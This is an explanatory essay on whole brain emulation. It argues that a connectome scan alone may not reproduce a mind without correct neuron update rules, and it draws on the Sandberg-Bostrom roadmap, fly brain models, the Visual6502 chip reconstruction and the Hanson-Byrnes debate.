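# Why copying the information in a brain may not yield the same mind

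## What copying a brain would involve

Whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap whose definitions the field still uses, describes the plan as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. An upload is a digital copy that someone claims to be a particular animal or person. Nobody has made an upload of a human, and the Allen Institute's article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that this is a few decades away.

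Copying a brain would arguably require both a scan and correct rules for how the brain's parts behave, because the scan does nothing without those rules. Discussions of uploading often treat the scan as the whole job, as if the data already contained the mind.

### Stored data and running programs

A game file for the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, does nothing on a modern laptop. The file is a string of numbers, some of which are instructions for a processor the laptop doesn't have, while others are pictures and starting positions. The numbers cannot run themselves, so to play the game, someone has to write an emulator, a program that carries out the old machine's rules on the new one. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a 2026 article from the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on how to validate brain emulations, gives this everyday example, in which the emulator recreates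 the Commodore's instruction set and timing and the old software then runs unmodified.

Sandberg and Bostrom say that copying a brain requires the same two things: a database with all the necessary low-level information, and knowledge of the "local update rules" that carry the brain from one moment to the next. A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, states that even a flawless scan achieves nothing without a working model to run it, and that a flawless model can't represent a particular brain until someone has mapped that brain's connections.

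The comparison with an old home computer makes copying a brain seem easier than it would be. Engineers designed the Commodore and wrote down how it worked, but no such documentation exists for neurons. The brain also does not keep its program and its data apart, since signals change the synapses that carry them.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that each hold a small voltage across their outer membrane. Signals from other cells raise or lower that voltage. When it passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down a long fibre, the axon, towards other cells. In the 1920s, the English physiologist Edgar Adrian found that a stronger stimulus makes a sensory nerve fibre spike more often (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Many neurons in the worm *C.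 elegans*, however, seem to pass on smoothly varying voltages without spiking.

Neurons meet at synapses. When a spike arrives, the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which raises the next cell's voltage (excitation) or lowers it (inhibition). Some neighbouring cells also share current directly through tiny pores called gap junctions.

Other chemicals, including dopamine, serotonin and a large family of signalling molecules called neuropeptides, act more slowly and widely. They can change how strongly whole groups of neurons respond, a process called neuromodulation. Neuropeptides can act for seconds to hours, partly because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them away. The worm C. elegans has only about 300 neurons, but its genome codes for more than 300 neuropeptides.

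Synapses also change with use. In one common pattern, a synapse grows stronger if the sending cell fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker if the order is reversed. Lasting changes like these are called plasticity, and learning depends on them. A full account of a brain therefore has to cover events that take anywhere from a millisecond to decades, a range of about twelve orders of magnitude.

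### Scanning, translating and running

To scan a brain, technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and image each slice with an electron microscope. The images are sharp enough to show single synapses but show very little chemistry. They mostly don't show which receptors are at a synapse, or which ion channels (the protein pores that make a cell more or less excitable) are in a cell's membrane. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. It can also label chosen proteins, but nobody has used it on anything near the scale of a human brain.

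Software then lines up the images of the slices and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. It sometimes cuts one neuron into pieces or fuses two together, and people correct these errors by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting the local axon branches of a single large neuron in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours of human work, although one recent AI system raised proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

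A connectome alone cannot be run as a simulation. The modeller also has to choose a neuron model, the equations that determine how a simulated neuron turns its inputs into outputs, and then set the thresholds, the delays, the strength of each synapse and whether it excites or inhibits. Many of these values come from recordings of living cells. Ideally the recordings and the scan would come from the same animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired datasets exceptionally rare.

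To run the model, a computer repeatedly updates every neuron by a small step of time. The simulated brain also needs something to respond to, so modellers connect it to a simulated body in a simulated world. Light or touch in that world makes the sensory neurons fire, spikes in the motor neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the senses pick up. The virtual flies that the company Eon Systems showed in 2026 ran in such a loop.

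### The rule for a single neuron

The simplest widely used spiking model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell as a leaky store of charge: inputs fill it, the charge drains away, and the neuron fires if the level reaches a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain. Each neuron *i* follows this equation:

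$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})}{T}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's voltage and $dv_i/dt$ is how fast that voltage is changing. $V_{rest}$ is the voltage to which the neuron returns when left alone. $T$ sets how quickly it returns. The term $g_i$ is the combined push from the neurons that connect to it, and this push fades on its own timescale, $\tau$:

$$\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

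Whenever an upstream neuron *j* fires, $g_i$ jumps by an amount $w_{ji}$:

$$w_{ji} = n_{ji} \times s_j \times W_{syn}$$

The number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is $n_{ji}$. The sign $s_j$ is +1 if neuron *j* excites and −1 if it inhibits, and $W_{syn}$ is the effect of one synapse. If the voltage $v_i$ reaches the threshold, neuron *i* fires, and its voltage drops to the reset value and stays there for a short refractory period.

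| Quantity | Value in the fly model | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses from *j* to *i*, $n_{ji}$ | different for each pair | the wiring scan |
| Sign, $s_j$ | +1 or −1 | a prediction of each neuron's transmitter, plus the assumption that glutamate inhibits |
| Effect of one synapse, $W_{syn}$ | 0.275 mV | tuned to give a chosen response in a feeding neuron |
| Resting and reset voltage | −52 mV | earlier fly models and recordings |
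| Threshold | −45 mV | earlier fly models and recordings |
| Return time, $T$ | 20 ms | earlier fly models and recordings |
| Fading time of the push, $\tau$ | 5 ms | earlier fly models and recordings |
| Delay after a spike | 1.8 ms | earlier fly models and recordings |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | earlier fly models and recordings |

Only the first row comes directly from the wiring scan, but the values in the other rows strongly affect whether a neuron fires. If neuron *j* fires once and reaches a resting neuron *i* through ten excitatory synapses, $g_i$ jumps by 2.75 mV, and $v_i$ rises to about 0.4 mV above rest some nine milliseconds later before falling back. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so a single volley has to arrive through roughly 160 synapses at once to make the neuron fire. If $W_{syn}$ were doubled, about 80 synapses would be enough, even with the same connectome.

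Shiu and colleagues adjusted $W_{syn}$ until strong activation of the fly's sugar-sensing neurons drove a motor neuron for feeding at about 80% of its maximum rate. *From perception to valence*, a later study that used the same model, raised and lowered this value to make activity spread further or less far through the network. Other values also vary between models. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* uses a different model of fly neurons, with a resting voltage of −70 mV and a threshold of −50 mV, a gap of 20 mV instead of 7 mV. The researchers explained that they assumed common values because nobody had measured them directly in the cells concerned, and that the exact values were not crucial for their purpose. That is reasonable for a study of how a circuit tracks direction, but a copy of one particular brain would have less room for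 such assumptions.

A copy can represent the brain in finer detail. Hodgkin-Huxley models follow the separate flows of sodium and potassium through a neuron's membrane, and multi-compartment models divide the cell into many connected segments. These models reproduce behaviour that the simple neuron cannot, such as local spikes in a single branch, but they also contain many more parameters that a wiring scan does not supply.

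### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it works the same way inside. A language model trained on a person's diary would be a simulation. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail.

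Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a system have a state $x$ that changes by a rule $f$ under an input $I$, and let a second rule $h$ turn the state into an output $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = h(x(t))$$

A copy simulates the original system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same series of inputs. It emulates the original if its $f$ is also the same once each state of the copy is paired with a state of the original. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge, so no copy of a brain would strictly meet these definitions. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

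A behavioural match means that the copy gives the same outputs as the original in the situations tested. Functional equivalence means that, at a stated level of detail, the copy goes through corresponding internal states and so responds as the original would in any situation.

The web edition of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a floor for calling something an emulation at all. A "minimal brain emulation" must:

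- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- include a diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without branches (the fly model's neurons are of this sort);
- run at the timescale of spikes.

A model can meet the minimum requirements without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat fidelity, meaning how closely the copy's activity and behaviour agree with measurements of the original, as a separate quantity. The requirements also leave out plasticity and neuromodulation, so a model could meet them without being able to learn. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion piece for lay readers, Schons also requires what he calls a biologically faithful emulation to include the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, interacting neuromodulators,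 non-neural cells and a virtual body.

Even "whole brain" is a matter of convention. An earlier edition of the report set the threshold at 90% of the neurons, and the web edition raises it to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The fly model's 127,400 neurons are about 91% of the report's rounded count of 140,000, so the model meets the 90% threshold but not the 95% one.

### The size of the task

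At a resolution of 10 nanometres in each direction, raw images of a mouse brain, which is half a cubic centimetre in volume, contain about 5 × 10¹⁷ points. With two bytes for each point, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate roughly 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes) for a human. The web edition halves both figures, as one byte per point would. The report cites an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images up to 128-fold. The network that researchers want from them is far smaller, a few petabytes (thousandths of an exabyte) for a human brain according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

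Recording living activity is harder. The following shares, which Schons gives, are the largest that anyone has recorded at once with single cells resolved.

| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | about 300 | about 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 1% |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 2% |
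| Human | about 86 billion | about 0% |

The fly figure may be too low, since the technical report mentions recordings of tens of thousands of fly neurons. The report's mouse figure is about 1%. Either way, no animal's recordings reach the threshold for a whole brain. Most of these recordings also last minutes or hours and come from microscopes that take 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many neurons.

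Researchers can spend years imaging dead brain tissue, but they have to record a living brain's activity as it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore regard mapping a human connectome as a vast engineering job, but expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. The numbers those recordings would have supplied would have to come from the brain's structure or from other animals.

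### What "the same mind" can mean

People who disagree about uploading often have different standards for success. The least demanding standard is that the copy behaves as the original did, including how it talks, chooses and moves. A simulation could meet this standard, at least for a while.

Functional equivalence, which here means having the same internal workings as the original, is a stricter standard than behaving the same way. A functionally equivalent copy will also behave like the original, but a copy could behave like the original and still work differently inside. Carboncopies insists on functional equivalence for brain emulation and wants researchers to check the activity of the model's neurons against the living animal's.

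Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "mind emulation" only for a copy accurate enough to produce the "phenomenological effects of a mind", including what it is like to have one. Philosophers dispute whether a copy that works in the right way would therefore have experiences. *Duplicating the Brain* describes a well-known disagreement between David Chalmers, who holds that replacing a person's neurons with computer chips one at a time would leave their experience unchanged, and Mazviita Chirimuuta, who objects. No measurement can settle the matter at present, because there is no agreed way to measure consciousness even in humans, as the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper points out in *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of MIT researchers' opinions from the McGovern Institute.

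The last standard is that the copy be the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom's "person emulation" emulates one particular mind, so a model of a typical human brain wouldn't qualify, however well it worked. The emulation would need the individual's own memories and synaptic strengths. Some people would still deny that it was the same person, because the original might die while the copy carried on.

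### The argument in steps

The case against relying on the data alone runs as follows.

1. A scan of a brain is a record of its structure at one moment. Nothing happens in a computer that holds the record until a program applies rules that carry each state of the network to the next.
2. The record does not settle what those rules are. The same wiring gives different activity under different thresholds, synaptic strengths and chemistry.
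3. People therefore have to supply the rules from elsewhere, by measuring living tissue or by working out how the mechanisms operate.
4. Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that they have supplied the right rules, because wrong ones can produce the same behaviour in the situations that anyone has tested.
5. A copy that runs on the wrong rules differs from the original in its internal workings, and sooner or later in what it does, learns and remembers. Such a copy is not the same mind.

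If all five hold, even a flawless scan may fail to yield the same mind.

Hardly anyone disputes the need for rules. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly ask for them, and their optimism depends on the rules being local, so that researchers who know how each part responds to its neighbours need not understand how the whole produces a thought. Byrnes doubts that this can work. In *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he argues that building a circuit's behaviour up from its neurons is very hard even for modellers who know what the circuit is supposed to do and can keep adjusting the model until it behaves that way.

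A different objection to the final step is that it needs an account of which errors matter, since every model has some errors and a person survives many small changes to the brain. The answer depends on the standard used to judge the copy. An error too small to show in conversation could still fail a standard based on the brain's internal workings.

The claim that the record does not determine the rules is strongest for a bare connectome. It is weaker for a scan that also records the proteins at each synapse, because chemistry and physics limit what those proteins can do. In principle, researchers could derive the missing rules by simulating synapses molecule by molecule. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that, with present algorithms, each measurement obtained this way would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a laboratory experiment on living neurons.

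## The view that a detailed copy needs no understanding of the mind

People who expect brain emulation to work think that researchers can learn the rules an emulation needs by studying each kind of brain part separately in the laboratory, without a theory of how the parts together produce a thought. If they are right, researchers could copy a mind long before understanding how it works.

### Knowing how a brain responds without knowing why

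Sandberg and Bostrom think that emulating a brain mostly requires knowing how its tissue responds to signals, rather than why the tissue is organised as it is.

Suppose, to take their example, that the brain ties separate features into one concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A model built by someone who had never heard of this theory would still produce the rhythms and their effects, as long as the rhythms arise from properties of neurons and networks that the model reproduces correctly.

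Sandberg and Bostrom expect a successful project to need a broad understanding of low-level processes but much less understanding of high-level ones. Researchers need a theory of what matters to decide which data to collect, and they need to know what to look for when they test the result. For example, an early target on the roadmap is a model that shows activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep, and a researcher who doesn't know what slow-wave sleep looks like can't tell whether the model has produced it.

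### The level at which detail stops mattering

Neurons contain molecules and molecules contain atoms, so a modeller has to choose how much detail to include. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level at which the larger and slower processes no longer depend on the details of the smaller and faster ones. Physicists call this scale separation. A model that was accurate at that level could ignore everything below it.

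An emulator can reproduce what a computer does by following the bits and ignoring the currents in the chip. The currents vary continuously, but the circuits treat each voltage as either a 0 or a 1. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies change large ones, so nobody can predict the large flow without simulating the small eddies too.

Nobody has shown which of these the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple description of how signals and synaptic strengths change could replace the detailed chemistry. It might also lie a little deeper, where a chemical's concentration could stand in for its individual molecules. They admit that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off.

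In an experiment Houweling and Brecht published in 2008, stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it sensed. Very small disturbances can therefore grow into differences in behaviour. This counts against models that lump many neurons together, but not against the view that modelling single neurons or synapses is enough, because such a model would include the stimulated neuron.

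The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where the organisers informally polled the experts on how much detail an emulation would need. They used a scale that John Fiala, a participant, had introduced. Its middle and lower levels are as follows, each adding to the one above.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | individual neurons that spike, and synapses that change |
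| 5 | ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8–9 | the states of protein complexes and where in the cell they sit |
| 10 | single molecules |
| 11 | quantum interactions |

Most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. Fiala thought a model needed at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or deeper to account fully for what ion channels and other cell chemistry contribute. The fly model described earlier is at about level 4, though its synapses never change. A show of hands among people interested enough to attend is weak evidence about the brain, but it shows that the view's own supporters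 thought an emulation would need much more than a wiring diagram.

Simulating a brain at a finer scale requires more computing power and data but less theory, because scientists understand the mechanics of molecules far better than they understand what a region of cortex computes. A modeller who distrusts the available neuron models can therefore, in principle, use a finer scan and a larger computer instead, and later discard whatever details turn out not to matter.

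This approach only helps if it is feasible to copy the necessary detail. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model that has all the relevant properties of the original, and Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, asks which properties those are. He argues that if they extend to individual molecules, emulation won't be feasible in the near future, or even by 2064, the date by which Sandberg gave it a 50% chance. If a wiring diagram were enough, emulation would be a very hard but feasible engineering job.

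### Porting software from an old machine

Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the Oxford workshop, compares brain emulation to moving a program from one computer to another. He means the method described earlier for the Commodore 64 game, in which an emulator runs the old program unchanged. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulated people, or "ems".

In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson contrasts running an old program on an emulator with watching the program, guessing how it works and writing a new one that behaves similarly. With an emulator, the programmer doesn't have to guess. Emulating a brain, he says, would take cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He expected all of these within roughly a century.

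In January 2011 the writer Tim Lee objected that copying without understanding works for computers only because people designed them. The designers' specification determines which details of a computer matter. Neurons have no specification, so every simplified neuron model is a guess about what can be left out. Lee expected the small errors to accumulate across a whole brain, as they do in a long-range weather forecast. The Dish's *A Human Brain Of Ones and Zeros?* (2011) relayed part of the exchange.

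In *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011), Hanson answers that evolution did something close to designing the brain. Any device that processes signals can vary physically in far more ways than its signals do. To relate inputs to outputs reliably, it has to keep the irrelevant variation from affecting those signals. Unlike the weather, brains evolved over millions of years to process signals, so their signals should be well insulated from the rest of their physics. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, Hanson adds that spikes, which carry most of the brain's signals, are especially easy to distinguish from other activity in a cell.

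This is a good reason to expect some insulation, but it doesn't show how much. Engineers keep the parts of a chip separate partly so that they can understand their own work. Brains evolved without anyone needing to understand them, so evolution could make use of any chemical side effect that happened to help. Any side effect used this way would become part of the signal, and the model would have to include it.

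Hanson cites as evidence the 200,000 people who already had artificial ears, which replace the ear's function without simulating its tissue. He also points out that people still think fairly well after a knock on the head, or on drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal. The ears are weaker evidence than they seem, because a living brain receives the implant's output and can learn to interpret it, which makes up for some of the device's errors. In an emulation, every cell would be an approximation, and no original tissue would be left to adapt. The drugs are better evidence because they disturb many cells at once, but their effects wear off, whereas a wrong rule for how cells behave would keep affecting what the copy learned.

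Hanson also sets a lower standard than reproducing the same mind. He wants emulations that could replace human workers in most of the economy, and he writes that the equivalent of a brain on mild drugs would be good enough for that. A copy could meet that standard and still differ a good deal from the person whose brain was scanned.

Lee replied that Hanson had changed his position, from simply scanning and porting a brain to working out which of its signals matter. He added that knowing the parts might not make the whole computable. Biologists knew a great deal about proteins, for example, but could not in general compute how they fold. Since 2020, however, the AI system AlphaFold has accurately predicted the folded shapes of a great many proteins. AlphaFold learns from known structures and does not simulate the movement of atoms, so its success is little evidence about whether a bottom-up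 simulation of a brain would be practical.

Much therefore depends on how simple a neuron's signal processing is. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson bets that it is fairly simple. A model can leave out what a cell does to fight infection and stay alive. His main evidence comes from the first stages of sight and hearing, where simple models of what the cells do for the brain already work well. This evidence doesn't settle whether simple models would also work for cells involved in memory or planning.

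### Replacing neurons one at a time

Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson are mostly concerned with what a copy would do, whereas David Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips concerns what it would experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks), Chalmers (1995) defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same kind of experience when they are in corresponding states.

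Functional organization here means the pattern of cause and effect among a system's components. A specification of it lists the components, their possible states, and how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. It doesn't include what the components are made of. Chalmers thinks that for a brain, a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

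Opponents find this hard to believe. Ned Block imagined the people of China organised to interact as neurons do, and thought it bizarre that this would create a mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to create one, yet they do. To get past these conflicting intuitions, he asks what would happen if a brain's neurons were gradually replaced with artificial parts.

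In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that does exactly the same job. Converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back again. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron and links the two chips directly, without converters. The surgeon repeats this until no neurons are left. Because every chip does what its neuron did, the person behaves the same way throughout.

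If the all-silicon system at the end has no experiences, then the person's experience either vanished at one particular replacement or faded along the way. If it vanished at one replacement, then swapping that single neuron with its silicon substitute and back would switch all of the person's experience off and on. Chalmers considers this very implausible, because no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump of that kind.

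If the person's experience faded, they must at some stage have been only dimly conscious. Chalmers calls the person at this stage Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink, and he complains about noise that he barely hears. He is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers knows of no case like this, and finds it more plausible that Joe's experience never faded.

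Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility and accepts that an opponent can reject it, though only by accepting something implausible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is even compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials could have the right organization.

Chalmers's thought experiment assumes that each chip has the right relation between inputs and outputs, and that if glia turn out to matter, the surgeon replaces them with equally accurate parts. It gives a reason to think that correct parts, correctly connected, would preserve a mind, but no reason to think that anyone can find out what those parts have to do.

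### A processor copied from photographs

A team of engineers called Visual6502 carried out something like this plan on a computer chip, the MOS 6502. This chip was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and an almost identical version, the 6507, ran the Atari video game console. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how the team reconstructed it.

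The team removed the packaging of several chips with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through light microscopes. The 72 images totalled 342 megapixels. Software and people then traced the layers of metal and silicon, much as they trace neurons in a brain scan, and found 3,510 transistors that act as switches. Another 1,018 transistors, more than a fifth of the total, did not show up clearly because the microscopes couldn't capture the layer that identifies them. The team inferred their positions from the rest of the circuit.

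The result was a complete connectome of the chip, and the team could run it because they already knew what a transistor does. Each switch has three terminals, and two of them connect only when the voltage on the third, the gate, is high. The remaining 1,018 transistors are pull-ups, which keep a wire at a high voltage unless something connects it to ground.

A small circuit shows how much depends on this rule. An output wire has a pull-up, and two switches, controlled by inputs A and B, sit in series between the wire and ground. The output goes low only if both switches close. The table below gives the output under the real rule and under a made-up rule in which a switch closes when its gate is low.

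| A | B | Output if a high gate closes the switch | Output if a low gate closes the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same wiring makes a NAND gate, a basic building block of computers, under the real rule and an OR gate under the other. A whole processor simulated with the wrong rule would not run any of its old programs.

The team also reconstructed the Atari's graphics chip. With the right rule, the simulation, which tracks the voltage on every wire, booted Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and drew their frames on a screen. Nobody could play the games, because the version in Jonas and Kording's study ran 1,000 clock cycles a second, about a thousandth of the original's speed, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware. Still, the makers of the copy did not need to know how the games worked for them to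 start up correctly.

### Neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand

Jonas and Kording then treated the simulated chip as if it were an animal's brain and the three games as its behaviours. They had data that neuroscientists can only wish for, including every connection and the state of every transistor at every moment. They also knew how the chip worked, so they could check their findings. "Unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level," Jonas said in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

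Jonas and Kording applied seven standard kinds of analysis to a processor. A good analysis should have recovered what electrical engineering students learn about how it works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an arithmetic unit or the registers (small stores for the numbers in use).

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
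|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | several apparent types | the switches are all of one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | some seemed necessary for a single game | they do general jobs, such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's switching with screen brightness | a few were strongly tuned to brightness | the tuned ones examined had no direct role in setting it |
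| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | weak between pairs, strong across the group | the underlying interactions are very simple |
| Average the activity over areas of the chip | rhythms much like those of a brain | the rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one area's past activity predicts another's | some true links, some missing | the missing links exist |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | some matched the clock and the read-write signal | true, but little help in explaining the processing |

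The second of these analyses imitates studies of brain damage. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, made no difference for 1,565, and stopped just one game for 186. An incautious researcher could therefore have concluded that some transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong.

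None of the analyses revealed the chip's cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording studied the chip only while games were starting up, and they say the methods might have worked better if they could have made it repeat one simple operation. They also warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. Even so, the failure is hard to blame on a shortage of data.

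People often cite the study as a warning about brain maps. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, for instance, takes it to show that a complete wiring diagram doesn't reveal what a system computes. That is a fair reading for explaining a system, but the study is encouraging for copying one. Although the analysts learned little from the chip's wiring diagram, the diagram and the transistor's rule were enough to run the games, as Hanson and the roadmap predict.

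Jonas and Kording note, however, that the simulation was easier because transistors behave in a known and perfectly regular way, whereas neurons are partly random and vastly more complex. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and a similar variety of proteins at each synapse. All neurons signal in the same basic way, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), but practically every other feature varies between types and even between individual cells.

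A digital chip also removes small errors at each step, because a slightly wrong voltage still counts as the intended 0 or 1. Spiking is similar, since a neuron either fires or doesn't. But the timing of spikes and the strength of synapses vary continuously, and no known mechanism in the brain rounds them off as cleanly.

### What the view needs to be true

Researchers would need a catalogue of the brain's parts to do for a brain what Visual6502 did for the chip. The catalogue would have to sort every part into a kind, with few enough kinds to study. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* points out that no official catalogue exists. Byrnes, who thinks that emulation will require reverse engineering, suspects that the brain has about as many odd kinds of component as it has kinds of circuit. If so, studying the parts would save little work. The catalogue could still be manageable if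 cells of one type differ only in a few measurable quantities, such as their thresholds.

Researchers would also have to measure the rule that each kind of part follows. This favours the view somewhat, because single neurons are among the things neuroscience understands best. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that biologists can be fairly satisfied with their account of how one neuron works, and that identifying the brain's larger modules is harder. An emulation could be built without identifying those modules, but it would need a tested rule for every type of neuron, which a general account does not provide. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that characterising even individual regions of a mouse's brain takes tremendous effort with the best current tools.

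Finally, the scan has to show each cell's type, or researchers can't tell which rule to apply to it. Visual6502 could fill in 1,018 missing transistors because chips of that kind follow known design principles. Brain researchers might do something similar if a neuron's shape and position reliably indicate its type. But if neurons that look alike can follow different rules, the scan must also record what distinguishes them, which is presumably why Hanson asks for chemical as well as spatial resolution. The Oxford workshop agreed that images should resolve 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, but that figure doesn't specify which molecules a scan would have to identify.

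## The view that a copy fails unless its mechanisms are understood

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies what particular parts of the brain are for, doubts that anyone could copy a brain by measuring its parts without understanding them. He gave his reasons in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (November 2023). He expects that if uploads ever arrive, they will come from people who have reverse-engineered the brain by working out what its parts do for the animal and how they do it.

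Byrnes agrees with Hanson that the first step is to scan a human connectome and collect as much other data as possible. He thinks this is the slow and expensive part. In Hanson's approach, the finished program is a gigantic list of neurons, their properties and their connections. In Byrnes's approach, researchers work out the brain's learning algorithms and write them as a readable program, with named variables for things like prediction errors. The scan supplies the huge tables of learned values that make the program one particular person. If the program needs something the scan missed, the researchers go back and measure it.

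Byrnes would prefer that Hanson's route worked, because he worries about advanced AI. People could run a copy that nobody understood, but they would struggle to alter it. If the brain's algorithms were published, anyone could build modified and more dangerous versions.

### Finding the fault in a copy

If researchers build the gigantic list, run it, and find that it behaves strangely, many omissions could be responsible, because every model leaves things out. Byrnes argues that a team that doesn't know what the missing parts do can't tell which omission made the simulation differ from the data, how much it matters, or how to fix it. If the team had left out changes in gene activity, for example, someone who knew what those changes did in the relevant brain region could judge what the copy had lost and perhaps find a simpler substitute.

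Even a copy that seems to work will never match the data perfectly, and whether the match is close enough depends on what each part is supposed to do.

Trial and error is a poor way to find faults that need more than one repair. If a copy lacks 20 features and needs a particular two of them to work, adding each one alone will not fix it, and there are 190 pairs to try.

Hanson's side can reasonably reply that researchers could compare the copy's activity with the original's, neuron by neuron, and look for where the two first diverge. An engineer can find a faulty transistor this way without knowing what program the chip is running. However, the method needs recordings of the original brain, and nobody can record more than a tiny fraction of a human brain's neurons. The debugging argument is therefore much stronger for a human than for a zebrafish larva, in which researchers have recorded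 most of the neurons at once.

### How oxytocin neurons fire together

Byrnes's most detailed example is the reflex that releases milk when young animals suckle. In a rat, about 9,000 neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, make the hormone oxytocin and release it into the blood through the pituitary gland. Each normally fires one to three spikes a second, out of step with the others. About every five minutes during suckling, they all burst together, and each fires 50 to 150 spikes within one to three seconds. The resulting pulse of oxytocin makes the mammary glands release milk.

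Physiologists recorded these bursts in the 1970s but couldn't explain them, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions link the oxytocin cells to each other. Byrnes quotes Gareth Leng, a neuroscientist who worked on the problem, as writing that the explanation took another twenty years after experiments had defined the questions.

Leng was part of the team whose computer model finally reproduced the bursts. In *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network* (2008), Rossoni, Feng and colleagues gave 48 model neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule as the fly model, then added several mechanisms that a connectome doesn't contain.

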